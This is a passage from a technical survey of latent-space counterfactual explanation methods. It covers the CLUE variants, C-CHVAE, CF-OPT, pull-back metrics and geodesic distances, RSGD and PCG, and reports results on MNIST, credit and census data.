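Here $D$ measures diversity and $\lambda_D$ sets its weight. In the main experiments $D$ is the determinant of a table whose entry for answers $i$ and $j$ is $1/(1+d_{ij})$, where $d_{ij}$ is the latent distance between them. For two answers at distance $d$ this gives

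$$D=1-\frac{1}{(1+d)^2}$$

Identical answers score 0, answers one unit apart score 0.75, and answers three units apart score 0.94. The reward therefore mostly discourages duplicates and increases little as answers move to opposite ends of the ball.

The experiments used ten answers per input, with a radius of 4 on MNIST and 1 on the Credit data. Raising $\lambda_D$ improved nearly every other measure of diversity too, but slightly increased average uncertainty. Ten answers are also easier to read than 100. However, distance between codes only approximates difference between explanations, so two answers far apart in latent space may still give a reader the same information.

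### One shift for a whole group

The same paper introduces GLAM-CLUE, which replaces the search with a single latent translation $\theta$ for a whole group of inputs, such as all the uncertain 4s. To explain a new uncertain 4, the program encodes it, adds $\theta$ and decodes the result. Training chooses $\theta$ to minimise

$$\lambda_\theta\lVert\theta\rVert_1+\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z\in Z}\ \min_{x\in X}\lVert g(z+\theta)-x\rVert_2^2$$

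where $Z$ holds the codes of the uncertain inputs and $X$ the inputs that the classifier is certain about. The first term keeps the shift small, and the second pulls each shifted digit toward its closest confident example.

On MNIST, GLAM-CLUE took 0.024 seconds per digit after about 18 seconds of training, while CLUE took 4.7 seconds per digit. The classifier labelled 98% of GLAM-CLUE's shifted 4s as 4, compared with 87% of CLUE's answers. This comparison favours GLAM-CLUE because CLUE is not required to preserve the class.

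The classifier does not appear in this loss and only sorts the training inputs into certain and uncertain groups, so $\theta$ describes how those groups differ in the VAE's latent space. They may differ in ways that the classifier ignores. Ley and colleagues got better results when they replaced the confident training digits with CLUE's answers, which do depend on the classifier's gradients, but generating those answers takes extra time.

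A single shift $\theta$ also works only if every member of the group needs the same change. If uncertain codes surround a cluster of certain ones, they must move in different directions, so no single $\theta$ works for all of them. Early trials on Synbols, a dataset of synthetic characters, had this kind of problem. GLAM-CLUE's training starts from the difference between the average certain and average uncertain input, and on Synbols this difference gave almost incoherent images. Ley and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of light and dark backgrounds within each class, and suggest splitting such groups into clusters first.

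### A sphere that grows until the decision changes

Instead of fixing a radius in advance, one can look for the smallest radius that works. C-CHVAE does this for tabular data. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, define the latent distance between two records as the distance between their codes, and search outward from the original code:

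1. Encode the record.
2. Sample codes at random from a thin shell around its code, between radius $r$ and $r+\Delta r$.
3. Decode each code and run the classifier on the result.
4. If any decision changes, return the one whose code is closest to the original.
5. Otherwise move the shell outward by $\Delta r$ and repeat.

(The printed algorithm gives the outer radius as $\Delta r$, which would leave the shell empty after the second round.) If the search leaves the range of the training codes, it stops and reports that no counterfactual fits the data.

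The search needs no gradients, so it works with a random forest as well as a neural network. Features that a person cannot change, such as age, go into both the encoder and the decoder as fixed conditions. The prior is a mixture of Gaussians instead of a single Gaussian, which encourages similar records to cluster.

In a toy example, the data form three clusters, and the classifier accepts a point if its second feature exceeds 6. Two methods that work directly on the inputs moved points from the lower right cluster straight up, into a corner with no data. Most of the points C-CHVAE produced were in regions with data.

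On two credit datasets, the records C-CHVAE suggested were outliers less often than those of the three rival methods, by up to 20 percentage points on one dataset. They also tended to require larger changes, measured by how many percentiles a person would have to move on each feature. A short latent distance means that the new record is near the old one in the VAE's latent space, which doesn't account for effort, so the advice may still be hard to follow.

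Random sampling becomes inefficient as the latent space grows. In 20 dimensions, a random step typically moves only about 22% of its length along any given direction. When Ley and colleagues sampled codes at random around uncertain digits, they got much better answers by following the gradient from those samples than from the samples alone.

Later work found other limits. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) reports that C-CHVAE usually finds close counterfactuals but fails on some tasks where the fixed features are strongly related to the changeable ones. It attributes these failures to the encoding and decoding steps. If age nearly determines income in the training data, the decoder can barely change income while age stays fixed. *TABCF* (2024) adds that C-CHVAE and similar methods round categorical features during the search, which biases them toward changing some types of feature over others.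 *An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data* (2025) raises the more basic objection that training the latent space without supervision may lower the quality of the counterfactuals. Such training doesn't use the classifier's predictions, so records that the classifier treats alike may not be close together in the latent space.

### Inputs with no natural distance

*CF-OPT* (Vivier-Ardisson, Forel and colleagues, 2024) recommends the squared distance between codes, $\lVert z_0-z\rVert_2^2$, when there is no meaningful distance between inputs. The method explains systems in which a neural network predicts costs and a solver then picks the plan with the lowest cost. In the paper's main example, the network reads a map from the game Warcraft and estimates the cost of crossing each patch of terrain, and the solver finds the shortest path. An explanation is a changed map on which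 a different path becomes best.

This is a reasonable fallback when nobody has judged how much each feature matters, but it weights the features arbitrarily. The VAE represents a feature in the latent space according to how much that feature helps reconstruction, so a bank might care a great deal about a feature that barely changes the code. In the Warcraft experiments, Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues still measured distance between the maps' pixels and used the latent space only to keep the maps plausible.

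An added penalty, $\beta(\lVert z\rVert_2-7.97)^2$, keeps the length of the code close to that of a typical sample from a standard Gaussian. When a standard Gaussian has many coordinates, nearly all samples lie at about the same distance from the origin, roughly $\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ coordinates. With 64 coordinates, the average distance is about 7.97. Raising $\beta$ gave maps that a VAE could reconstruct with less error, which is a common sign that an input resembles the training data.

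A straight path between two ordinary codes can leave the shell and the region where the decoder was trained, even if the encoded data match the prior exactly. For example, two random codes of length 8 in 64 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the point halfway between them has a length of about 5.7, and almost no samples from the prior are that short.

### Three meanings of "smooth"

All these methods rely on a smooth latent space, but the word covers three separate properties:

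- the decoded input changes gradually as the code moves;
- the classifier's output changes gradually along the same path;
- no empty regions lie between the codes of real data.

A latent space can have any one of these without the others, so each needs its own test.

One can test the decoder by taking equal steps along a line in latent space, decoding each code and comparing how much the image changes from step to step. Most of the available evidence is about averages. In the ∇-CLUE experiments, answers closer to the original code were also, on average, closer in pixels. This supports using latent distance as a rough limit, but a stroke could still appear suddenly in a single step without showing up in the average.

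Latent distance can also be large when hardly anything has changed. Ley and colleagues slid an MNIST digit across the frame and measured its distance from the original in both pixel space and latent space, as a fraction of the distance to an empty image. A five-pixel shift distorted both measures, although a person still sees the same digit. MNIST digits are centred, so little in its training data pushed the VAE to represent position separately from shape. A limit on latent distance may therefore rule out a harmless shift while still allowing a change of class.

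**The classifier.** A gradual decoder does not guarantee a gradual classifier. If the code moves in direction $v$, the classifier's output changes at the rate

$$\nabla f\big(g(z)\big)^\top J_g(z)\,v$$

where $J_g$ describes how the decoded input responds to small changes in the code. A smooth decoder keeps $J_g$ small, but $\nabla f$ belongs to the classifier and can still be very large. The flat and steep curves that Theobald and colleagues found between pairs of digits are an example. CF-OPT's shortest path is an extreme case: it stays the same under most small changes to the map and then jumps. The gradient of the path is zero almost everywhere, so Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues follow the predicted costs of the paths instead.

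Readers should see the classifier's output plotted at many points along the path before accepting that a small latent distance means a nearby decision boundary. Antorán and colleagues make such a plot for one CLUE search, tracking the aleatoric entropy from the starting code to the final one.

In an appendix, Antorán and colleagues describe training a VAE with only two latent coordinates on MNIST. They decoded codes from across the latent space and measured the classifier's entropy for each. Digits of the same class formed clusters. Codes from the gaps between clusters decoded to poor digits that the classifier was uncertain about, as did codes from the outer edge of the space, where the prior has little density.

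Gaps in the latent space complicate any explanation of uncertainty. The classifier's prediction for a decoded image may have high entropy because the original digit is ambiguous, or because the code lies in a gap and the decoder has produced a bad image. In the second case, a search may lower the entropy only by moving out of the gap. Comparing the entropy for the original image with that for its reconstruction before the search helps distinguish the two cases. If the reconstruction has much higher entropy, part of the later drop comes from correcting the VAE's error.

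C-CHVAE's stopping rule does not catch these gaps, because it checks whether a code lies between the smallest and largest training values, and a code in a gap between two clusters can meet that condition. CF-OPT's check has a similar limit. It found that 52.1% of the training codes had lengths within 0.5 of the expected length, exactly the share that the prior predicts. This confirms the codes' lengths but not their directions, so clusters with gaps between them could give the same figure. A more direct check is to measure how far a new code lies from its nearest training codes.

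### Why the gaps arise

The cause is a mismatch between the prior $p(z)$ and the aggregate posterior, the distribution of the encoded data. With $N$ training inputs, the aggregate posterior is the average of the encoder's distributions:

$$q_\phi(z)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_\phi(z\mid x_i)$$

*Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) describes the holes as regions that are likely under the prior but that the decoder almost never meets in training. The VAE objective does penalize the mismatch, but only as one part of the KL term:

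$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x_i)\,\|\,p(z)\big)=I(x;z)+D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

$I(x;z)$ is the information that codes carry about inputs, and good reconstruction requires it. Training can leave some mismatch if doing so improves reconstruction. More training may not remove the mismatch. *Characterizing and Avoiding Problematic Global Optima of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) shows that it can occur even at the best possible value of the objective.

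Dai and Wipf (2019), in *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models*, explain why reconstruction wins. Suppose inputs have $d$ entries but lie on a manifold with only $r$ dimensions, and let $\gamma$ be the variance of the decoder's Gaussian. Near a good solution, twice the training loss behaves like

$$(d-r)\log\gamma$$

As reconstruction improves, $\gamma$ shrinks and the loss falls without limit. For MNIST, with $d=784$ and $r$ around 10, halving $\gamma$ lowers the loss by about 270 if the reconstructions improve to match. This gain doesn't depend on how the codes are distributed, so training keeps refining the manifold rather than learning how the data are spread along it. Holding $\gamma$ at a larger value doesn't solve the problem, because it blurs the reconstructions and can also spoil the match.

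### The two-stage VAE

Their remedy is to train a second VAE on the codes of the first:

1. Train an ordinary VAE and sample a code $z$ for every training input.
2. Treat these codes as a new dataset and train a small second VAE on them, with its own latent code $u$.
3. To generate data, draw $u$ from a standard Gaussian, decode it to $z$, and decode $z$ to an input.

The codes fill all the dimensions of the first latent space, so for the second VAE $d=r$ and the term that favoured reconstruction vanishes. Its training can then focus on where the codes lie. The two VAEs must be trained separately, because when Dai and Wipf trained them together, the results were no better than with the first VAE alone.

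In their 2019 tests, they scored generated images by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower score is better. The second stage lowered FID from 54.5 to 12.6 on MNIST and from 60.5 to 44.4 on celebrity faces. Part of the MNIST gain reflects a weak starting point, since a single VAE with a different decoder loss reached 16.6.

Antorán and colleagues used the two-stage design only for the model that generates synthetic data for their evaluation. CLUE itself searches the latent space of an ordinary VAE, including its gaps. Searching over $u$ instead would keep the search closer to real codes, but removing the gaps can make the decoder less gradual. Suppose the codes form two narrow clusters on a line, at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. A decoder that maps a standard Gaussian $u$ exactly onto them moves $z$ by about 3.2 as $u$ goes from −0.1 to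 0.1, but by only 0.2 as $u$ goes from 0.1 to 0.3, so the gap has become a very steep step.

Newer models try to match the two distributions in a single stage. *Matching aggregate posteriors in the variational autoencoder* (2023) estimates the aggregate posterior from the codes during training and pushes it toward the prior. *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) describes some models of this type as using an encoder that returns a single code without noise. In an ordinary VAE, that noise makes the decoder map neighbouring codes to similar inputs, so a user who picks a noise-free model to avoid gaps should also test its decoder along the search path.

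## Measuring latent distance through the decoder

The straight-line distance between two codes depends partly on how training happened to arrange the latent space. Two VAEs can fit the same data equally well and still put the same pair of inputs at different distances. To avoid this, one can measure the length of a latent path by how much the decoded input changes along it. This takes more computation, and it only works if the decoder produces sensible outputs in regions without data.

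### One curve with two sets of codes

Suppose a decoder has one latent coordinate, which is always positive, and two outputs, $g(z)=(z,z^2)$. The codes 1, 2 and 3 decode to (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), which lie on a parabola. We can replace every code $z$ with $w=z^2$ and change the decoder to $(\sqrt{w},w)$. If we transform the distribution over codes in the same way, the new model generates exactly the same data, but the three points now have the codes 1, 4 and 9.

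| | From (1, 1) to (2, 4) | From (2, 4) to (3, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between codes $z$ | 1 | 1 |
| Distance between codes $w$ | 3 | 5 |
| Length of the decoded path | 3.17 | 5.10 |

The decoded path length is the distance along the parabola, which is the same for both models because relabelling the codes does not move the curve. The distances between codes do change, and no amount of data can show which distances are right. If a user limits a search to codes within 1 unit of the code for (2, 4), as δ-CLUE would, the search can reach both neighbouring points in the first model but neither in the second.

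### What a fixed Gaussian prior rules out

A VAE normally has a fixed prior, which rules out this relabelling because the square of a Gaussian variable is not Gaussian. With one latent coordinate, the only continuous, reversible relabellings that preserve a standard Gaussian are leaving the codes alone and flipping their sign, and neither changes distances.

With two or more coordinates, there is much more freedom to rearrange the codes. Rotating the whole space preserves both the Gaussian and the distances, but *Only Bayes should learn a manifold* (Hauberg, 2018) describes a swirl that preserves only the Gaussian. It rotates each code $z$ around the origin by $\sin(\pi\lVert z\rVert)$ radians. Every code keeps its distance from the origin, so the overall distribution stays the same, but codes at different distances turn by different amounts. For example, (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0) start 1 unit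 apart. The swirl turns each by 1 radian, in opposite directions, and they end up about 1.77 units apart.

The swirled model fits the data distribution exactly as well as the original. The training objective may still favour one of them, because an encoder that returns independent Gaussian coordinates may suit one arrangement of the latent space better than the other. Such a preference would narrow the choice, but it would give no reason to think that distances in the favoured arrangement are meaningful.

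### The pull-back metric

The decoder's Jacobian $J(z)$ is a matrix whose columns give the rate at which the decoded input changes as each latent coordinate changes. A small step $\Delta z$ therefore changes the decoded input by about $J(z)\,\Delta z$, and the squared size of that change is

$$\lVert g(z+\Delta z)-g(z)\rVert^2\approx \Delta z^\top M(z)\,\Delta z,\qquad M(z)=J(z)^\top J(z)$$

The matrix $M(z)$ is the pull-back metric, which *Beyond Local Linearity* (2026) describes as a standard tool for studying the latent spaces of generative models. In the parabola example it is a single number, $1+4z^2$ for the first model and $1+1/(4w)$ for the second. At the point (1, 1), a step of 0.01 in $z$ corresponds to a step of about 0.02 in $w$, and both formulas give a decoded change of about 0.022.

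Adding up such small changes gives the length of any latent path $\gamma(t)$ that runs from $t=0$ to $t=1$:

$$L(\gamma)=\int_0^1\sqrt{\dot\gamma(t)^\top M(\gamma(t))\,\dot\gamma(t)}\;dt$$

Here $\dot\gamma$ is the path's velocity. The shortest path between two codes is called a geodesic, and its length is the geodesic distance between them.

Geodesic distance is measured along the surface that the decoder can produce, so it can be longer than the straight-line distance between the two decoded inputs. If the parabola also had negative codes, −1 and 1 would decode to points that are 2 apart in a straight line but 2.96 apart along the curve. For images, the straight line in pixel space is a cross-fade between the two pictures, which a good decoder would not produce.

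In practice one finds a geodesic by optimisation. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, draw a smooth curve between the two codes, decode points along it, and adjust the curve to minimise

$$\sum_i\big\lVert g(\gamma(t_i))-g(\gamma(t_{i-1}))\big\rVert^2$$

They square the length of each decoded step because the plain total length does not depend on how the points are spaced along the curve, which leaves the problem poorly determined. Squaring favours steps of equal decoded size. Computing this sum requires only decoded outputs, not an explicit Jacobian.

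### Making empty regions expensive

The metric above can make paths across gaps in the latent space far too short. Hauberg placed codes on a circle in a two-dimensional latent space and fitted a function that mapped them to points with 1,000 coordinates. The shortest paths should have followed the circle. When the fitted function levelled off to a constant away from the data, paths through empty space had zero length there, so the shortest paths left the circle. Hauberg calls such regions "teleports". When the function extrapolated linearly instead, the shortest paths cut almost straight across the circle. These experiments used kernel regression rather than neural networks, but a neural decoder also has to extrapolate into gaps, and nothing in its training makes paths through them long.

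Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, solve this with the decoder's uncertainty. A Gaussian decoder produces $\mu(z)+\sigma(z)\odot\epsilon$, where $\mu$ is the mean output, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of each entry, $\epsilon$ random noise, and $\odot$ multiplication entry by entry. Averaged over the noise, the metric is

$$M(z)=J_\mu(z)^\top J_\mu(z)+J_\sigma(z)^\top J_\sigma(z)$$

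The second term measures how fast the standard deviation changes. If $\sigma$ is small near the data and large in the gaps, it has to rise and fall again along every path across a gap. Suppose that for one output $\sigma$ rises from 0.1 at the edge of a gap to 2 in the middle, then falls back to 0.1. Any path that crosses there has a length of at least 3.8, even if the mean output stays constant.

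The term depends on changes in $\sigma$, so a large but constant $\sigma$ contributes nothing. In an informal survey, Arvanitidis and colleagues found that public VAE code commonly fixes the variance at 1 everywhere. A metric computed from such a model gives no protection against gaps. Training an ordinary network to output $\sigma$ does not help much, because its values are arbitrary in the gaps, where it has no training data.

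They therefore model the precision, $1/\sigma^2$, with a network that falls towards zero away from the data:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2(z)}=W\,v(z)+\zeta,\qquad v_k(z)=\exp\big(-\lambda_k\lVert z-c_k\rVert^2\big)$$

The centres $c_k$ come from clustering the training codes, and $\lambda_k$ sets how quickly each centre's influence fades. The weights $W$ are positive, and $\zeta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Far from all the centres, $\sigma$ levels off at $1/\sqrt{\zeta}$ and the second term of the metric vanishes again. This term therefore acts as a wall around the data, which keeps short paths inside but has no effect on a search that starts far outside.

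In 2017 they tested this metric by clustering the codes of MNIST digits without using the labels. Replacing straight-line distance with geodesic distance raised a score of agreement with the true classes from 78% to 94% for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and from 65% to 81% for 5, 6 and 9. *Pulling back information geometry* (2021) extends the approach to decoders whose output is not Gaussian, by measuring changes in the whole output distribution instead of in its mean and standard deviation.

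### Which distances survive retraining

Syrota and colleagues proved in 2025 that geodesic distances are identifiable, meaning that the data distribution fixes them. Suppose models $a$ and $b$ generate the same data. Take a code from model $a$, decode it, and find the code in model $b$ that decodes to the same input. This defines a relabelling $A(z)=g_b^{-1}(g_a(z))$. Since $g_b(A(z))=g_a(z)$, the chain rule gives $J_a=J_bJ_A$, and therefore

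$$M_a(z)=J_A(z)^\top M_b(A(z))\,J_A(z)$$

A small step in model $a$ thus has the same decoded length as the matching step in model $b$. The same holds for whole paths, including the shortest one. Angles and volumes are identifiable for the same reason.

The proof needs a smooth decoder and four assumptions:

- the latent space is compact, which in practice means closed and bounded;
- the decoder is injective, so two different codes never decode to the same input;
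- the Jacobian has full column rank, so every small latent step changes the decoded input;
- all the decoders under comparison can produce the same set of inputs.

Compactness is a technicality, and one can check the rank after training. A decoder that ignores a latent coordinate would fail that check. Injectivity is the main problem for VAEs, because an ordinary decoder is not guaranteed to be injective. If two distant codes decode to the same image, $g_b^{-1}$ is not well defined, and the distance from that image to another can depend on which of the two codes one starts from. The proof also requires the two models to match the same distribution exactly, but retrained networks match it only approximately.

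Straight-line distances are identifiable only if the surface that the decoder produces has no curvature. A rolled-up sheet of paper has no curvature in this technical sense, because it can be unrolled without stretching, but a sphere does, so every flat map of the Earth gets some distances wrong. Zero curvature is not sufficient, however. The parabola has none, since any curve can be straightened, yet the straight-line distances between its points changed from one model to the other. These distances agree with the geodesic distances only if the difference between two codes equals the length of the curve between their points.

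To test the theory, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different random starting weights. They chose 100 pairs of test inputs at random and measured both distances for every pair in every model. For each pair, they divided the standard deviation of each distance across models by its mean. A result of 0.1 means the distance typically varies by about 10% from one trained model to another.

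They ran the test on three classes of MNIST, with two latent coordinates and a decoder that is injective by design. They also ran it on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, with 64 coordinates and an ordinary decoder, where they checked the rank but did not enforce injectivity. Geodesic distances varied less in both cases, with t-statistics of −8.64 on MNIST and −22.33 on CelebA. The p-values are 1.00 because the null hypothesis was that geodesic distances vary less, and the data are consistent with it. The opposite test would give a p-value close to zero.

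The size of the improvement is less clear, because the paper shows the variation as histograms and gives no averages. Some of the improvement may also come from computing the geodesics with an ensemble of decoders. Each model had eight to represent uncertainty, and averaging over them makes any measurement more stable.

On CelebA, the faces along a geodesic looked much like those along a straight line. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) had already found surprisingly little curvature in VAEs trained on CelebA and on photographs of house numbers. Geodesics may therefore add little for someone who only wants to look at the images along a path, but they matter more to someone who uses distances to limit a search or rank its results.

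### A search that takes the decoder into account

In *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024), Pegios, Feragen and colleagues use the pull-back metric to search for counterfactuals. Their method, RSGD, computes the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the code, multiplies it by the inverse of the metric, and takes a step of fixed length:

$$r=M(z)^{-1}\,\nabla_z\,\ell\big(f(g(z)),y'\big),\qquad z\leftarrow z-\eta\,\frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert_2}$$

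Here $g(z)$ is the decoder's mean output, $f$ the classifier, $y'$ the target class and $\eta$ the step length. Suppose moving along the first latent coordinate changes the decoded input ten times as fast as moving along the second, so that $M$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. If the gradient is (1, 1), then $r$ is (0.01, 1), and the search moves almost entirely along the second coordinate. Both coordinates lower the loss equally fast, but the second does so with a much smaller change to the input. At the edge of the data, the variance term makes distances in the outward direction large, so the search turns to follow the edge.

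Pegios and colleagues point out that relabelling the codes does not change the route such a search takes through the data. It can change the speed, however, because the formula divides $r$ by its ordinary length in latent space. In the parabola example, a step of 0.1 from the point (1, 1) covers about twice as much of the curve in the first model as in the second. Two equivalent VAEs can therefore give different answers after the same number of steps. Dividing by $\sqrt{r^\top M r}$ instead would give every step approximately the same decoded size.

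A second version, RSGD-C, also takes the classifier into account. It treats the classifier as $f(x)=\text{sigmoid}(w^\top h(x))$, where $h(x)$ is the last hidden layer and $w$ holds the final weights. It then measures a change in the input by how much that hidden layer changes:

$$M_X(x)=J_h(x)^\top J_h(x)$$

Pulling this back through the decoder gives the latent metric $J_\mu^\top M_XJ_\mu+J_\sigma^\top M_XJ_\sigma$. The decision boundary is flat in the hidden layer, so without the variance term, $r$ is the latent step that moves the hidden activations in the direction closest to perpendicular to the boundary. A drawback is that this metric assigns short lengths to latent directions that barely change the hidden layer, even if they change the input a great deal.

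To show the effect of a gap in the data, Pegios and colleagues generated points on a wavy sheet in three dimensions with a hole in the middle. Plain gradient descent in a VAE's latent space left the data, while both Riemannian versions avoided the hole. Plain descent in a normalizing flow, a generative network with an exact inverse, went through the hole. From one starting point, RSGD and RSGD-C took very different routes. The example has only two latent coordinates and a deliberate gap, so it shows how the metric works but not how often the problem occurs in practice.

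### Results on census and credit data

The larger tests used two tables. Adult contains census records, and its classifier predicts whether a person earns more than \$50,000 a year. Give Me Some Credit contains financial records, and its classifier predicts financial distress. The searches started from 7,859 Adult records and 1,220 credit records that the classifiers had correctly classified as negative. Each VAE had five latent coordinates, and every search used a step length of 0.1.

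These are the Adult results without an added distance penalty. Features run from 0 to 1, so a total change of 1 equals one feature moving across its whole range.

| Steps | Search | Predictions flipped | Total change | Distance to nearest training record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | plain descent | 99% | 2.97 | 0.20 |
| 50 | RSGD | 70% | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 50 | RSGD-C | 67% | 1.03 | 0.04 |
| 100 | plain descent | 99% | 3.37 | 0.33 |
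| 100 | RSGD | 96% | 1.44 | 0.06 |
| 100 | RSGD-C | 95% | 1.41 | 0.07 |
| 150 | plain descent | 99% | 3.65 | 0.41 |
| 150 | RSGD | 97% | 1.80 | 0.05 |
| 150 | RSGD-C | 97% | 1.83 | 0.05 |

The 50-step rows exaggerate the advantage of the Riemannian searches. The two distance columns cover only records whose prediction flipped, and the 30% that RSGD had not yet flipped were probably the ones that needed the largest changes. Plain descent also kept moving after crossing the boundary. By 150 steps nearly every search had succeeded, and RSGD's changes were still half as large as plain descent's.

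Penalising the distance between the decoded record and the original, much as REVISE does, is a simpler way to achieve much of the same reduction. When Pegios and colleagues repeated the searches with this penalty, 50 steps of plain descent flipped 99% of predictions with a total change of 1.60. RSGD without the penalty needed 100 steps to flip 96%, with a change of 1.44, and by 150 steps its changes were slightly larger than those of penalised plain descent. But RSGD stayed closer to real records, at 0.06 from the nearest one after 100 steps, compared with 0.12 for penalised plain descent after 50. The metric therefore improves plausibility more than it reduces the size of the change.

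The training settings may also have put plain descent at a disadvantage. The KL term in the VAEs' loss had a weight of only 0.0001, so the prior had little influence on where the codes lay. A VAE with the usual weight might have fewer gaps for plain descent to enter.

On average, each search changed about one feature per record that a person cannot change, which in Adult are age, sex and race. That feature was probably age. Adult has six continuous features, including age, and RSGD changed 6.0 features on average after 50 steps, which suggests that it changed every continuous feature and almost never switched a category. Plain descent changed 6.9, so it seems to have switched categories more often. Getting usable advice from RSGD still requires holding some features fixed.

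On the credit data the differences were smaller. After 50 steps without a penalty, plain descent had flipped 100% of predictions, RSGD 89% and RSGD-C 81%, with total changes of 1.56, 1.21 and 1.11. After 150 steps RSGD had flipped only 93%, and its total change was 1.62, compared with 1.83 for plain descent. At equal levels of confidence, RSGD-C moved records further from the original than RSGD did. Pegios and colleagues suggest that RSGD-C's routes might be more realistic because the classifier guides them, but they did not test this. Another possible explanation is that RSGD-C made large moves in directions that barely affect the hidden layer.

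### Computation and calibrated variance

RSGD needs the decoder's Jacobian at every step, and RSGD-C needs the classifier's as well. This is easy with five latent coordinates and a dozen features, but the amount of computation grows quickly with the size of the networks. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) notes that approximate geodesics take little compute when the decoder is lightweight.

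For larger networks, one can train a small network to approximate the metric. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) does this for the internal activations of a language model, where the exact metric needs a Jacobian through the rest of the model at every point on the path. On a task about weekdays, points on the approximate geodesics differed from those on the exact ones by an average of 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. This might also work for a large image decoder, but the result comes from one task on a language model.

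The variance term is harder to scale up. It has to be small near the training codes and large elsewhere, and Pegios and colleagues say that existing methods for this, including the network of Arvanitidis and colleagues, only work in low-dimensional latent spaces. For higher dimensions they suggest an ensemble of decoders, as Syrota and colleagues used, whose disagreement marks the empty regions. Before relying on the metric, a user can plot $\sigma$ along a line between two clusters of codes. If $\sigma$ does not rise in the gap, the metric will not keep the search out of it.

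### Choosing how to compare inputs

The pull-back metric removes the arbitrariness of latent distance by measuring changes in the input, but someone has to decide how to measure those changes. For a loan application, this again means deciding how many pounds of income equal one year of age. Syrota and colleagues reply that most data come with units, which makes the choice easier, and that stating the choice openly makes the analysis more transparent. But Arvanitidis, Hauberg and Schölkopf (2020), in *Geometrically Enriched Latent Spaces*, warn that an identifiable distance is not necessarily a useful one. They show how to design the input metric for a purpose, such as lengthening paths through images of people without blond hair so that the shortest path between two faces favours blond ones. Two users with the same VAE and different input metrics can therefore get different geodesics, and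 both results are identifiable.

Pixel distance works badly for photographs. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) tested several metrics on images of animal faces, human faces and plant leaves, using StyleGAN, a large image generator that also decodes latent codes but is not a VAE. When distance was measured in pixels or in the features of an ordinary classifier, the search for counterfactuals often returned adversarial examples, even though the generator had produced every image.

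Their own method, PCG, compares images by the internal features of a network trained to resist adversarial examples. It also adjusts a whole path instead of a single code:

1. Encode the input and a real image of the target class, and join the two codes with a straight line.
2. Keep both ends fixed and shorten the path under the new metric for 200 steps.
3. Release the target end and run 300 more steps that also minimise the classification loss, with a weight that rises fivefold every 50 steps.
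4. Every 50 steps of this second phase, move the end of the path to the point closest to the input that the classifier already assigns to the target class.

On the animal faces, every method flipped between 92% and 98% of predictions, so the flip rate hardly distinguished them. Zaher and colleagues also used a score that is positive when a result lies closer to real images of the target class than to other images. PCG scored 0.74, RSGD 0.03, RSGD-C 0.05 and REVISE −0.48. The network that computed this score had also been trained to resist adversarial examples, which favours PCG, but PCG still had the best FID with ordinary features, at 8.3 against 12.9 for RSGD.

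This comparison does not fully test the method of Pegios and colleagues. StyleGAN returns a single image for each code, with no estimate of uncertainty, so this version of RSGD had no variance term to keep it out of empty regions. PCG also had an advantage because it started from a real image of the target class.

PCG took 3.4 minutes per image on an Nvidia H100 processor, compared with 1.6 minutes for plain descent and 5.7 for RSGD, which has to solve a system of equations at each step to apply the inverse metric. PCG's time rose from 3.4 minutes with 10 points on the path to 10.9 with 25, although the images changed only slightly more smoothly with more than 10 points.

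PCG's metric comes from a third network, separate from the generator and the classifier being explained. The metric discourages the faint patterns that produce adversarial examples, but an ordinary classifier may rely on such patterns. If a classifier separates cats from dogs partly by a barely visible texture, PCG will tend to change the ears and muzzle instead. The resulting image is a counterfactual and looks plausible, but it may not be faithful, because it can hide the texture that the classifier responds to most strongly.

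## Learning latent factors that change the classifier's output

A better distance measure keeps a search near real data but does not show which latent coordinates matter to the classifier. To identify those coordinates, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues include the classifier in the VAE's training.

### Two parts of the code

The latent code has two parts, $(\alpha,\beta)$. The $K$ coordinates of $\alpha$ are the causal factors, which are trained to have a large effect on the classifier's output. The $L$ coordinates of $\beta$ hold the other information the decoder needs to reconstruct the input, such as the slant of a digit. The decoder $g$ maps both parts to an input, and the classifier assigns that input a probability for each class. $Y$ is a class drawn at random with those probabilities.

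Training maximises

$$I(\alpha;Y)+\lambda\,\mathcal{D}$$

where $I(\alpha;Y)$ is the mutual information between $\alpha$ and $Y$, and $\mathcal{D}$ measures how well the generated inputs match the data. For a VAE, $\mathcal{D}$ is the usual lower bound $\mathcal{L}$. The classifier's weights stay fixed. The method needs the classifier's probabilities and their gradient with respect to the input, but nobody has to label or name the factors in advance.

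Without the data-fit term, the decoder could produce whatever patterns change the output most, and those might well be adversarial examples.

### Mutual information and information flow

Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about $Y$ that comes from knowing $\alpha$:

$$I(\alpha;Y)=H(Y)-\mathbb{E}_\alpha\big[H(Y\mid\alpha)\big]$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the classes over all generated inputs, and $H(Y\mid\alpha)$ is their entropy among inputs that share one value of $\alpha$. For a classifier that detects colour, with red and blue shapes equally common, $H(Y)$ is 0.69 nats (entropy measured with natural logarithms). Colour then has a mutual information of 0.69 nats with the output, and shape has none.

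Mutual information measures association, which can arise without any influence. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, give an example in which two variables copy the same random bit. They share one bit of information, yet setting one of them by hand would do nothing to the other. Ay and Polani therefore define the information flow from $U$ to $V$ as

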